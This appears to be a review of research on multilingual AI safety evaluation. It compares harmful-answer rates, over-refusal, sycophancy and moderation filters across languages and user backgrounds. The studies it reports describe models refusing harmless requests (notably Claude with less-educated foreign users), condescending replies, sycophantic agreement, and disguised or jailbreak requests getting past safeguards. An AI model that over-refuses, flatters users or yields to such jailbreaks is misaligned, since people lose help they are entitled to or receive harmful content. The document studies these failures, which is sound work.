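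On XSafety, a different collection of requests, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Some of these configurations were different, with eight more from the GPT family and eight fewer from Grok. Whether a model is less safe in English evidently depends on what people ask it.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2...*, found a far larger gap in the opposite direction for Grok 4.1 Fast. Against one kind of jailbreak, the model stayed safe 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese. The Stanford test therefore doesn't show that Grok is generally safer outside English.

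The Stanford researchers don't know what causes the English failures. One possibility is that requests written in English lose some of their force in translation. They think this is unlikely, partly because the pattern appeared again in XSafety, which was translated with Google Translate, whereas MultiJail used human translators. But changing the translation method wouldn't remove the effect if the requests in both collections were originally written in English.

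The results for τ fit the usual expectation better. After the researchers adjusted for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the ordinary requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve theft, property crime and weapons.

The list of troublesome requests is less reliable because it depends on using English as the baseline. When the researchers repeated the analysis with other languages as the baseline, two lists of the 100 largest gaps shared about 55 entries on average. That is far more than chance would produce, but about 45 entries on each list still differed.

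### Smaller gaps in some newer models

The Stanford test included several models that were old or small by late 2026, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Some newer models vary little, at least between major languages. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in each of the nine language arrangements, which included English, Spanish and Chinese.

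Open models vary more. In Neuwinger and colleagues' results for 13 languages, Olmo-32B gave harmful answers to 1.1% of requests in Chinese and 26.8% in Belarusian. Qwen-27B stayed at or below 0.6% in all 13, including Amharic and Bengali. Open models therefore don't have to have a large gap between languages, and the risk to Belarusian speakers depends partly on which model they use.

GPT-OSS-20B refused many harmless requests in every language, including English, so its users pay for its low harmful-response rate whatever language they write in.

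*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) makes a case for reporting harmful answers and over-refusal separately. It describes a test of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on harmful requests and 250 safe ones in English and 11 other languages. Both models got worse outside English, but in different ways, and a single combined score would have hidden the difference.

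### Three results for one model in Yoruba

Tests of the same model can give very different results. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 requests from HarmBench, a well-known English collection, and on machine translations of them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The test took about two hours on a consumer computer.

Gaikwad dropped 25 requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics, because they turned out to measure fluency. The model would reproduce the material in English but could not write it in Yoruba. On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English, 5 in Tagalog, 7 each in Hindi and Yoruba, and 8 each in Swahili and Bengali. Across the five languages other than English, 35 of 375 answers were unsafe, or 9.3%.

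A statistical test put the probability of such a lopsided result at 0.13% if the true rates were equal. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because the 375 requests are the same 75 in five translations, so one badly worded or especially hard request can produce five failures. Two-thirds of the unsafe answers came from 25 of the original requests. English had no failures in 75 requests, but its true failure rate could still be nearly 5%. There probably is a gap in this test, but its size is very uncertain.

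Gaikwad suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training may explain the drop from the 79% that Yong, Menghini and Bach reported for GPT-4 in 2023 to the 9.3%. But Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B in 2025 on 572 other harmful requests, and it complied with 82.9% of them in Yoruba. In Gaikwad's test, it gave unsafe answers to 9% of the requests in Yoruba. Improved training can't explain this gap, because both tests used the same model.

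*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers was 23 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. The paper attributes this to the model's poor understanding of Yoruba. GPT-4o mini understood Yoruba better, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about equally safe in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

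Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba looks extremely unsafe, slightly unsafe or safer than in English, depending on the test. The tests used different requests, and at least two used different automated judges. Wang and colleagues translated the answers back into English before a guard model judged them. Gaikwad used a small version of Llama Guard 3, and no Yoruba speaker checked its labels. Comparisons between languages within one test have some value, but comparing percentages from different tests is nearly meaningless.

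### Unintelligible answers

Some answers make no sense. In the joint test, one model received a privacy question in Telugu about a man in Yokohama. It replied in barely comprehensible Telugu, then switched to English and wrote about Reykjavik and the actress Reese Witherspoon. The answer doesn't help anyone invade another person's privacy, but such an incoherent reply gives little reason to credit the model with good judgement.

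How testers count unintelligible answers can decide the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in another language. In English, it gives 15 harmful answers and 85 clear refusals. In the other language, it gives 12 harmful answers, 28 clear refusals and 60 unintelligible answers.

| Treatment of unintelligible answers | Failure rate in English | Failure rate in the other language |
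|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 15 of 100 (15%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Leave them out | 15 of 100 (15%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Count them as failures | 15 of 100 (15%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

Depending on how the answers are counted, the model looks slightly safer in the other language, half as safe, or almost useless. If the worry is that someone will get instructions for a crime, 12% is the relevant figure, because garbled instructions are little help. The 30% figure is an estimate of how often the model would comply if its language skills improved and its willingness to refuse stayed the same. If the concern is whether users get a usable reply, the relevant figure is the model's 72 failures.

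Counting only harmful answers therefore tends to make weak models look safe. Aya 101 is an extreme example from the Yoruba test. Its harmful-response rate was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but it scored only 0.28 for comprehension in Yoruba. *AfriGuard* (2026) warns of the same error in tests of refusals in African languages, where poor writing can be mistaken for a refusal.

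This problem matters much less for large commercial models. In the Stanford test, only 0.7% of answers were invalid or missing, and the researchers left them out. These were too few to explain Grok's results under any reasonable way of counting them.

### Errors in translation and judgement

A bad translation can change the request. Native speakers rated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions of the Stanford requests and found noticeable problems in 11% of them, although the collection's makers had described them as native translations. In one case, a request about starting a car without the key became a request about warming a car up, which a model could have answered helpfully without doing harm.

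Translation mistakes produced some of the most extreme results, but they had little effect overall. Translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in τ. In Gaikwad's test, leaving out requests on which two translation programs disagreed changed no language's rate by more than 2.4 percentage points. These checks can miss requests that are accurate but sound foreign. The Stanford team's native speakers looked at 30 well-translated requests with extreme results and found cultural or conceptual mismatches in 12, such as references to American institutions.

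Most researchers then use another language model to judge whether each answer is harmful. In the joint test, Vij and colleagues found that the model's judgments differed from people's on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, but on no more than 5% of the answers in English, Swahili, Malay or Cantonese. Most often, they differed because the model had rated as acceptable an answer that began with a warning and went on to give harmful information.

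The automated judge's error rate in Japanese was larger than the gap between most languages and English. If the institutes had relied on the judge alone, they could easily have missed a real difference or reported a false one. Their human reviewers guarded against this, but many other tests have no human review.

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, researchers gave an automated judge the same answers twice, once in the original language and once in English translation. The judge called 46.6% of 163 Igbo answers harmful in the original and 57.1% harmful in translation. Its two verdicts matched for 72.4% of the Igbo answers, compared with 94.7% of the Haitian Creole answers. Translation can distort an answer, so the higher figure for Igbo isn't necessarily more accurate. If it is, tests that judge Igbo answers directly make models look safer than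 they are.

The Stanford researchers took more care than most. Human reviewers checked a sample of 300 answers and agreed with GPT-5.2's safety judgments in 93% to 97% of cases. However, native speakers checked only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers. For the other non-English languages, including Swahili and Javanese, the reviewers relied on Google Translate.

Ma and colleagues separately tested GPT-5.2 as a judge. When it labelled responses about general kinds of harm, its F1 score was between 0.75 and 0.77 in all 17 languages, with English in the middle. Its scores varied much more on material based on individual countries' rules, with 0.76 in English and 0.55 in Arabic and Hindi. The Stanford requests are mostly of the general kind, so judging errors probably don't explain the English failures. However, all the languages that Ma and colleagues tested have more digital text than Javanese.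 They call their result "multilingual safety", but they measured how well the models judge other text, not how safely the models answer.

### Chance and unstable rankings

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request may draw a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. The Stanford researchers found that answers in low-resource languages were less consistent across attempts than answers in English. A test that records one answer per request is therefore less reliable in low-resource languages, where people most suspect a problem.

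The joint test used a single run for each language. The institutes repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and thought the results were consistent enough. But English was the most consistent language in the Stanford test, so stable results in English are weak evidence that results in Telugu or Swahili would also be stable.

The broadest test so far, Migone's *Global Security Blind Spots* (2026), covers English and 78 low-resource languages. The ten models tested gave unsafe answers to between 21.9% and 44.4% of the translated requests they had handled safely in English. However, the language families that looked riskiest were also prone to garbled translation.

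The rate is calculated only from requests that went well in English, so other languages can only match English or do worse, and a model that is less safe in English can't be detected. Some of those requests may have gone well by luck and would have failed in English on a second attempt. Migone also found that nine of the ten models changed rank when three versions of the calculation were applied to the same answers. This makes the ranking a poor guide to choosing the safest chatbot in a given language.

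Migone's employer has a commercial interest in the subject. Welo Data (2025) announced results from a test of the same size and described itself as a leader in multilingual training data. A company that sells such data benefits when developers believe they need more of it, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

### Tests that bear on harm to users

Most of the requests in these tests are about crime, private information or jailbreaking. The tests are therefore much stronger evidence for the first of the five claims, that safety varies by language, than for the third, that the users themselves suffer.

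For some requests in the standard collections, the test rewards the wrong behaviour. The Stanford researchers had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful the 315 original requests were, and it judged 45 of them harmless or mostly harmless. One asked how to stop criminals from using your credit card online. The test counts a refusal as safe, but refusing would leave a worried customer without help.

A more direct danger is that a chatbot will agree with a user who is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Someone who thinks a dangerous habit is harmless could be worse off if a chatbot agrees. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 38 languages in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. They tested six open models of modest size, which they argue are the kind that people with poor internet connections can run on their own devices.

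They avoided the problem of garbled answers by not asking the models to write anything. For each opinion, they prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. They then calculated how probable the model found each reply. For a request *x* and a reply *y* made of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), the score is:

S(x, y) = (1/N) × the sum of log P(each token, given x and the tokens before it)

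Dividing by *N* keeps longer replies from scoring lower just because of their length. If the agreeing reply scored higher, the researchers counted the model as sycophantic on that request. They tested 4,950 requests per language on 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities. The table shows how often each model gave the agreeing reply the higher score. The last column covers five languages almost absent from the usual training data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

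| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 nearly absent languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models agreed more often in the nearly absent languages than in the high-resource ones. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M did about as well in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones, which Shah and colleagues attribute to training aimed at some of the low-resource languages. Speakers of Hindi or Tamil, which are both in the low-resource group, would therefore have little reason to expect more sycophancy from Sarvam-M, but Khmer speakers would have reason to expect it.

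Poor comprehension of the language may explain much of the rise more simply than the collapse of safety training that Shah and colleagues describe. A model that can't read Khmer has no basis for preferring either reply, and if it effectively guesses, it will pick the agreeing one about half the time. Several figures in the last column are close to 50%. The gap was also about the same for harmless topics as for dangerous ones, as one would expect if the models had trouble with the language in general.

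Guessing can't fully explain the results, since several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But they might have preferred those replies because they used more common words. A model that guesses is not much better for the user than one that flatters, because neither can be relied on to correct a dangerous mistake. The models chose between prepared replies, so the test can't show what they would have written to a Khmer speaker.

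Medical questions can be used to check larger models for over-refusal. *HealMed* (2026) reports how often four commercial models explicitly refused open-ended medical questions in nine languages, based on 3,600 answers from each model. GPT-4o refused 2.0% of the questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, but none in English or German. Across all nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the questions, o4-mini refused 0.03%, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none.

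GPT-4o's gap was in the direction the theory of reproduction predicts, but it was small, and it almost disappeared in the newer GPT model. Most users in these languages would never get such a refusal. The count covers only open refusals that gave no useful information, so it would not include a vague answer or a wrong dose given to a Zulu speaker.

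## Audits of chatbots and filters in use

Tests that send the same requests in different languages don't fully reflect how people use chatbots, because people in Tehran and Lagos ask different questions. Some researchers therefore write requests around one community's news, laws and customs. Others audit chatbots in the form the public uses, including any web search and the company's own instructions. Both methods come closer to what people experience, but they make it harder to tell what causes a difference between languages.

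### The Iran war in Persian and English

In March 2026, during the US-led war with Iran, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American advocacy organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked four chatbots about the conflict in both languages. According to ADL's *Lost in Translation*, its researchers wrote eight questions that someone might ask after seeing conspiracy theories online, such as whether Americans were dying for Israel. They put each question ten times in each language to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1. That makes 640 answers, although ADL reports 800.

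The ADL judged all four chatbots' answers better in English. When the researchers asked whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", Gemini's response in English called the word antisemitic, but in Persian it mostly discussed strategy and national interests. Grok firmly rejected the claim in English that Donald Trump was a puppet for the Jews, but one of its Persian answers said only that he was not one "in the strictest sense".

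The audit contains few numbers and doesn't measure how often each chatbot softened its language. ADL's researchers read the answers for recurring themes, using machine translations of the Persian ones, and a native speaker checked a sample of 20. ADL also has strong views on what a good answer is. It applied what it calls a Western framework for identifying antisemitism, and one of the English answers it presents as better cites ADL as an authority. The headline of its July press release, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), is stronger than the published examples support. Two of the three Persian answers it quotes from Grok warn that the puppet phrase can be antisemitic or draw on old stereotypes about Jews.

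The chatbots' Persian answers were also less informative, and this finding doesn't depend on anyone's view of antisemitism. ChatGPT included nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones. Gemini's English answers named the war and mentioned American casualties, while its Persian answers treated the war as hypothetical and described what American involvement would probably look like. Perhaps the chatbots searched the web for the English questions and relied on older training data for the Persian ones, but ADL did not establish the cause.

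A test of the model alone, without web search, might have missed this failure, but an audit of the whole product can't show whether the model, the search tool or the company's instructions caused it. The result supports the third of the five claims, because the people who go without current information are those trying to follow the war in Persian. It is weaker evidence for the second, because Persian is the language of school and government in Iran, so many of the people affected are well educated.

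### Local crimes and customs

Harmful content often changes meaning in translation, and safety systems then miss it, according to research that Lemofouet and colleagues review. A translated safety test also leaves out crimes that exist in only one country. In South Korea, for example, many tenants pay their landlord a large lump-sum deposit called *jeonse*, which a fraudster can steal by forging property records.

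*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on such crimes in ten countries, using one language for each. Half the topics were the same in every country, such as phone scams, and half came from a single country's laws and news. AI models drafted the requests, and two native speakers per country chose the best. Another model then disguised each request in three ways, and the researchers kept only the versions that got past an existing model's safeguards.

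This selection makes high failure rates almost certain, so the comparisons are more informative than the rates. Ten leading models gave harmful answers to 44.8% of the requests on average. The rate was 34.5% for the United States and 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates, the highest of the ten countries. The rates don't consistently fall as the amount of digital text in a language grows, since the models did better in Indonesian (38.7%) than in Japanese (47.9%). Rates differed far more between models than between countries. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 2.8% of the requests and Mistral Large 3 to 98.8%.

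Topics specific to one country drew harmful answers only slightly more often than the shared topics (45.3% against 44.2%). Choi and colleagues point out that the shared topics also included local details, such as the name of a bank, which would narrow the difference. Even so, the result gives little reason to think that unfamiliar local crimes are a major weakness.

The models did much worse on local customs. In these scenarios, a user asks for help with an ordinary task and mentions in passing a plan that would cause offence or break the law. A user in Türkiye might plan to throw away leftover bread, which many people there consider disrespectful. A good answer warns the user. On average, the ten models identified the problem in 49.9% of these scenarios but in 83.2% of cases when asked about it directly in a short question, so they often failed to apply customs they could identify.

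These failures may embarrass users or get them into legal trouble. The models spotted 56.3% of the legal problems, which included restrictions on photography and online speech. They spotted only 31.5% of the mistakes about gifts and symbols, such as thanking someone in France with chrysanthemums, which signify death there.

On average, the models detected 69.5% of the problems set in the United States, 38.5% of those in Türkiye and 37.7% of those in India. Each country had its own scenarios, so the Indian customs may have been more obscure. Language seems to explain little of the gap. Choi and colleagues repeated the test in English for seven of the countries, and the average score was 47.5% in both English and the local languages. Scores in English were slightly lower for Spain, France and Germany, and 1.3 to 4.2 points higher for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan.

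An Indian user who switched from Hindi to English would therefore gain a few points at most, while the gap with the United States is 32 points. This fits poorly with the idea that AI systems are safer for people with more linguistic capital. A lawyer in Delhi with excellent English would get nearly the same poor advice about Indian customs as someone who speaks only Hindi.

Choi and colleagues tested 27 models built for particular countries, and most detected fewer than 15% of the problems in their own country. Some also looked safe because they didn't engage with the requests. Seven models gave harmful answers to fewer than 35% of the disguised requests, but four of those seven gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than proper refusals.

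### Translated and local requests in African languages

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether translated tests underestimate the danger in languages with less digital text than Hindi or Turkish. It compared three sets of harmful requests in English and seven African languages. The first was a translation of 100 requests from a well-known English collection. For the second, native speakers adapted the same requests to African settings, so that a question about cheating in online exams became one about Uganda's national exams. The third contained 343 new requests by writers in Nigeria, which translators adapted for each language.

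An AI judge sorted the answers into harmful answers, refusals and off-target replies. In the off-target replies, the model usually seemed not to have understood the prompt. The table gives averages for nine models, calculated from the published results. The African figures cover Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba.

| Requests | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Off-target, English | Off-target, African languages |
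|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests | 5.8% | 15.3% | 1.8% | 9.8% |
| Adapted to African settings | 17.0% | 20.5% | 7.0% | 19.6% |
| New requests from Nigeria | 22.5% | 20.0% | 7.7% | 23.0% |

Akinode and colleagues conclude that tests based only on translation underestimate the risk, and the table supports this. But local settings increased the rate of harmful answers even more in English than in the African languages. The rate in the African languages was almost ten points higher than in English for the standard requests, under four points higher for the adapted ones, and slightly lower for the new ones. Translated tests may therefore understate how often models fail but overstate how much worse they are outside English. Developers have had years to train their models on well-known English requests, which could explain why the models refuse those so reliably.

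The last row is less reliable than the second because Akinode and colleagues removed new requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which may have left an unusual number that work in English. They did not filter the adapted requests this way.

In all three sets, the models also refused less often in the African languages because so many of their replies were off-target. Native speakers who labelled a smaller sample of answers to harmful requests judged 63% of the Amharic answers off-target, but only 9% of the Swahili ones. They agreed with the AI judge on 57% of the Amharic answers and 80% of the Swahili ones, so small differences in the table mean little.

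If people with less money are more likely to use smaller, cheaper models, differences in economic capital could produce a language gap that richer users don't face. Across the three sets, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively cheap model, gave harmful answers to 13.9% of requests in English and 32.6% of those in the African languages. For the larger Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 10.9% and 7.5%.

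### Refusals and misunderstandings

Akinode and colleagues also tested for over-refusal with translations of 100 harmless requests, such as asking how to get an edge in online exams. The next table shows the average results for eight models.

| Language | Answered | Refused | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.6% | 47.8% | 12.6% |
| Swahili | 37.6% | 44.6% | 17.8% |
| Yoruba | 28.8% | 33.0% | 38.3% |
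| Average of six African languages | 32.5% | 39.6% | 27.9% |

The refusal rates are surprisingly high even in English, and the AI judge may have inflated them. But they don't show more over-refusal in African languages than in English. Yoruba speakers got fewer useful answers because the models misunderstood them more often, while Swahili speakers did almost as well as English speakers. GPT-5.2 answered more of the harmless requests in the African languages than in English, where it refused 72% of them.

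*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) also measured responses to harmful and harmless requests separately. In lower-resource languages, models often answered harmful requests and kept answering harmless ones. This is a serious safety failure, but speakers of these languages don't lose access to ordinary help through extra refusals.

When refusals vary by language, the subject of the request often matters more than the amount of text available in that language. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined requests to rewrite hateful messages without the hate. Models wrongly refused these requests substantially more often in Spanish, while false refusals stayed low in Chinese. Message length didn't explain the difference. The paper suggests that slang, idioms or cultural references triggered the Spanish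 refusals.

*PowerBench* cites a 2026 study by Pan and Xu, who found that models developed in China refused questions about Chinese politics more often in Chinese than in English. In *PowerBench*'s own test, which avoided Chinese politics, 22 models refused requests in Chinese about as often as the average for eight languages. Political restrictions are therefore a likely cause of the refusals that Pan and Xu found. People who can read English can get around these restrictions more easily than people who can't, so English is a form of linguistic capital in this case.

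Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) make a much broader claim about over-refusal, on weak evidence. In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, they argue that speakers of low-resource languages get both more harmful answers and more refusals of legitimate requests. It is a position paper from the proceedings of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and such papers argue for a view and need not report new experiments. In their main example, GPT-5 refuses to help a Javanese-speaking student who asks about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–66, but gives an English speaker a thoughtful answer.

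They cite *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) for this. But Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4, before GPT-5 existed, and sent it only malicious requests, so their results could not have shown how either model responds to a student's legitimate question.

Lucas and colleagues also cite Shen and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 gave relevant answers about 20 percentage points less often in low-resource languages. But Shen and colleagues counted proper refusals as relevant, and only nonsensical or unrelated replies as irrelevant. The drop therefore measures misunderstanding, as the off-target replies in *TukaBench* do. Lucas and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers publish false refusal rates for each language, but they don't have the data to show that the rates are higher in Javanese.

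### Filters that go by the wording

A guard model can block a harmless message that the chatbot behind it would have answered. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* examines whether such filters recognise what a message does or mainly react to its words. All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops the kind of harm-detection system they favour, but they tested openly available filters on public data.

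The tests used harmless and hateful messages in eleven languages. The harmless messages looked hateful because, for example, they quoted a hateful remark to condemn it or contained swearing used for emphasis. The hateful messages demeaned a group without using slurs, swearing or explicit insults. A filter that relies on vocabulary will tend to flag the harmless messages and miss the hateful ones.

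The study measured how well each filter separated the two kinds with the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that the filter gives a random hateful message a higher score than a random harmless one, counting ties as half:

AUC = P(hateful score > harmless score) + ½ × P(equal scores)

A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. People only say yes or no, so the study gave native speakers a balanced accuracy score:

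balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of hateful messages caught + share of harmless messages passed)

For a yes-or-no decision, AUC and balanced accuracy are equal. The comparison with native speakers favours the filters, because AUC ignores mistakes caused by a badly chosen cut-off. PolyGuard, for example, had an AUC of 0.87 in English. At its normal setting, it caught 99.3% of the hateful messages but passed only 39.3% of the harmless ones. This gave it a balanced accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.99 for native speakers.

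The five filters tested in eleven languages were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard. In 51 of the 55 pairs of filter and language, the filter did worse than native speakers by more than chance could easily explain. Three of the four exceptions were in French, and the fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch. The French result is weak evidence that the filters work well, since native speakers had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless French messages hateful.

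The word-list filter caught hateful messages largely because they named a group, with words such as "gay" or "black", and the same words caused its false alarms. In Arabic, where the list had few words, it flagged only 4.3% of the harmless messages but missed all the hateful ones. The larger guard models did much better in most languages, as the table shows for English and French, but not in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters.

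| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 63.0% | 5.0% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

A filter can both over-flag and under-protect a language if it barely separates hateful messages from harmless ones. PolyGuard's AUC in Arabic was only 0.59. Lowering the cut-off would catch more hate but flag even more harmless messages, so no cut-off would fix both problems. Native speakers classified the same messages with a balanced accuracy of 0.86, so the messages themselves were clear enough.

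PolyGuard missed far more hate in the Hindi messages than in the Arabic ones, although the paper presents Arabic as the language in which PolyGuard both raises the most false alarms and protects speakers least. Arabic's high false-alarm rate may also be luck, since the rates differed between languages by no more than chance would produce. The evidence is stronger that PolyGuard protects Arabic speakers less well than speakers of the nine languages other than Hindi.

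Chance affects any ranking of languages. In a simulation, the researchers gave ten languages the same 10% error rate and tested each on 100 messages. The measured error rates of the best and worst languages still differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 400 messages per language, the expected difference was 4.6 points. An audit with a few dozen questions per language will therefore nearly always find a worst language, even if the system's underlying error rate is the same in all of them.

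Both larger guard models missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language, but they also flagged the fewest harmless messages in Hindi. Reporting only false alarms would therefore hide the problem in Hindi too, because the models would seem to work best for Hindi speakers. Many people write informal Hindi in Latin letters online, so this failure could affect ordinary conversations.

The study shows the filters' weaknesses better than it shows what users of any platform experience. Its messages came from templates, and developers built the guard models to screen requests to chatbots, which is a different task from moderating hate speech. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, so the gaps may be wider in low-resource languages.

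Filters can also be uneven within English. Lucas and colleagues tested 20 safety classifiers on 50 English dialects. Without extra help, the classifiers were right 82.8% of the time in Standard American English and 67.1% on average in the dialects. Showing them eight examples reduced the gap to 1.8 points, but largely because accuracy in Standard American English fell to 67.7%.

Training on dialect examples worked much better, raising accuracy to 97.4% and almost closing the overall gap. The classifiers still missed harmful content more often in six of the dialects, by about six percentage points. Before this training, they did worst in White Zimbabwean English, 27.2 points below the American standard. White Zimbabweans were a privileged minority for much of the twentieth century, so the speakers a filter serves worst are not always those with the least linguistic capital.

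## Experiments on how models treat second-language English users

A chatbot may respond differently because of what it can infer about the writer, just as a filter may misjudge a message because of its dialect. To test this, researchers keep the request in English and vary the user's apparent background or way of writing. Bourdieu studied how speakers are received, so these experiments are closer to his subject than comparisons between languages are.

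### Four invented users

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), based at MIT, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions. They took 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, which covers science exams. They placed a short biography of an invented user before each question and, as a control, also asked every question without one.

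The main comparison used four characters. Dr Sharon Williams is a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and Jimmy is a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'". Dr Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is "not so perfect, yes?" Alexei comes from a Russian village with "not much school", where he fishes and repairs old cars. Each biography imitated its character's way of speaking, but the questions were in standard English.

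The table shows how often each model refused, meaning it chose none of the answers. It combines both sets of questions and groups the biographies by type.

| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, highly educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
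| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude refused less-educated foreign users about three times as often as in the control, which had no biography. Neither trait alone had this effect. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused every type of user less often than in the control.

Some of the refusals concerned ordinary health or school knowledge. Claude would not tell one less-educated user when ovulation usually occurs, or another which kind of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat. The second case is clearly over-refusal, because Claude answered the same question correctly when there was no biography.

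The researchers also read the refusals and judged 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less-educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. When asked about investing, Claude replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." It wrote as though it came from a village, so it had probably treated the biography as a part to play. That would make the reply more a misunderstanding than an expression of contempt, but the user would still get mock broken English instead of an answer.

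All three models gave significantly fewer correct answers on TruthfulQA for the less-educated and non-native characters than in the control. On SciQ, GPT-4's drop was not significant. MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* (2026) omits this exception and reports significant drops across all three models and both sets of questions. It also says that the models refused these users more often, although only Claude did. It calls the models state-of-the-art, but Claude 3 Opus was nearly two years old by then.

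### Education, nationality and the biography itself

Alexei and Dr Williams differ in much more than English and schooling. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore wrote two pairs of biographies, one for an American and one for an Iranian, and varied only the education within each pair. Without a biography, Claude answered 95.6% of the SciQ questions correctly. It scored 94.1% for the educated American, 91.7% for the less-educated American and 94.8% for the educated Iranian, but only 69.3% for the less-educated Iranian. Refusals don't count as correct answers, so they may explain part of this drop.

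GPT-4 showed no significant differences in the same comparison. Llama 3's SciQ score fell from 88.7% without a biography to 66.0% for the less-educated Iranian, but it also fell to 67.4% for the educated American. Prejudice against foreigners can't explain the drop for the American. The extra text probably lowered this small model's accuracy regardless of who was described.

The researchers acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results, and that people don't usually introduce themselves this way before asking a question. For one comparison of highly educated users, they adapted real PhD students' web pages, changing the names, countries and universities. With these more realistic biographies, Claude scored 2 to 6 percentage points lower for Iranians than in the control, but 3 to 4 points higher for Chinese users on TruthfulQA. Both differences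 were far smaller than the drop for the less-educated Iranian. The other two models showed essentially no differences between countries.

### Real writers and false labels

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native English speakers instead of using invented characters. The participants worded requests for tasks such as answering multiple-choice questions, classifying reviews and paraphrasing. The team then gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet.

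On tasks with an objectively correct answer, no model's accuracy differed by more than about one percentage point between native and non-native English speakers. GPT-4o scored 94% for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. Models were better at inferring the rating a food reviewer intended when the reviewer was a non-native speaker. GPT-4o scored 84% for non-native speakers and 77% for native speakers, whose ratings the models more often overestimated.

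These results mainly concern people with excellent English. Most of the writers rated themselves C1 or C2, the top two levels of the European scale for language learners. A beginner could get much worse answers.

Reusens and colleagues then told the models to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker. When the label was correct, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 88% on the objective tasks for native speakers and 63% for non-native speakers. When the researchers swapped the labels, it scored 63% on the native speakers' prompts and 87% on the non-native speakers', so the label caused the drop.

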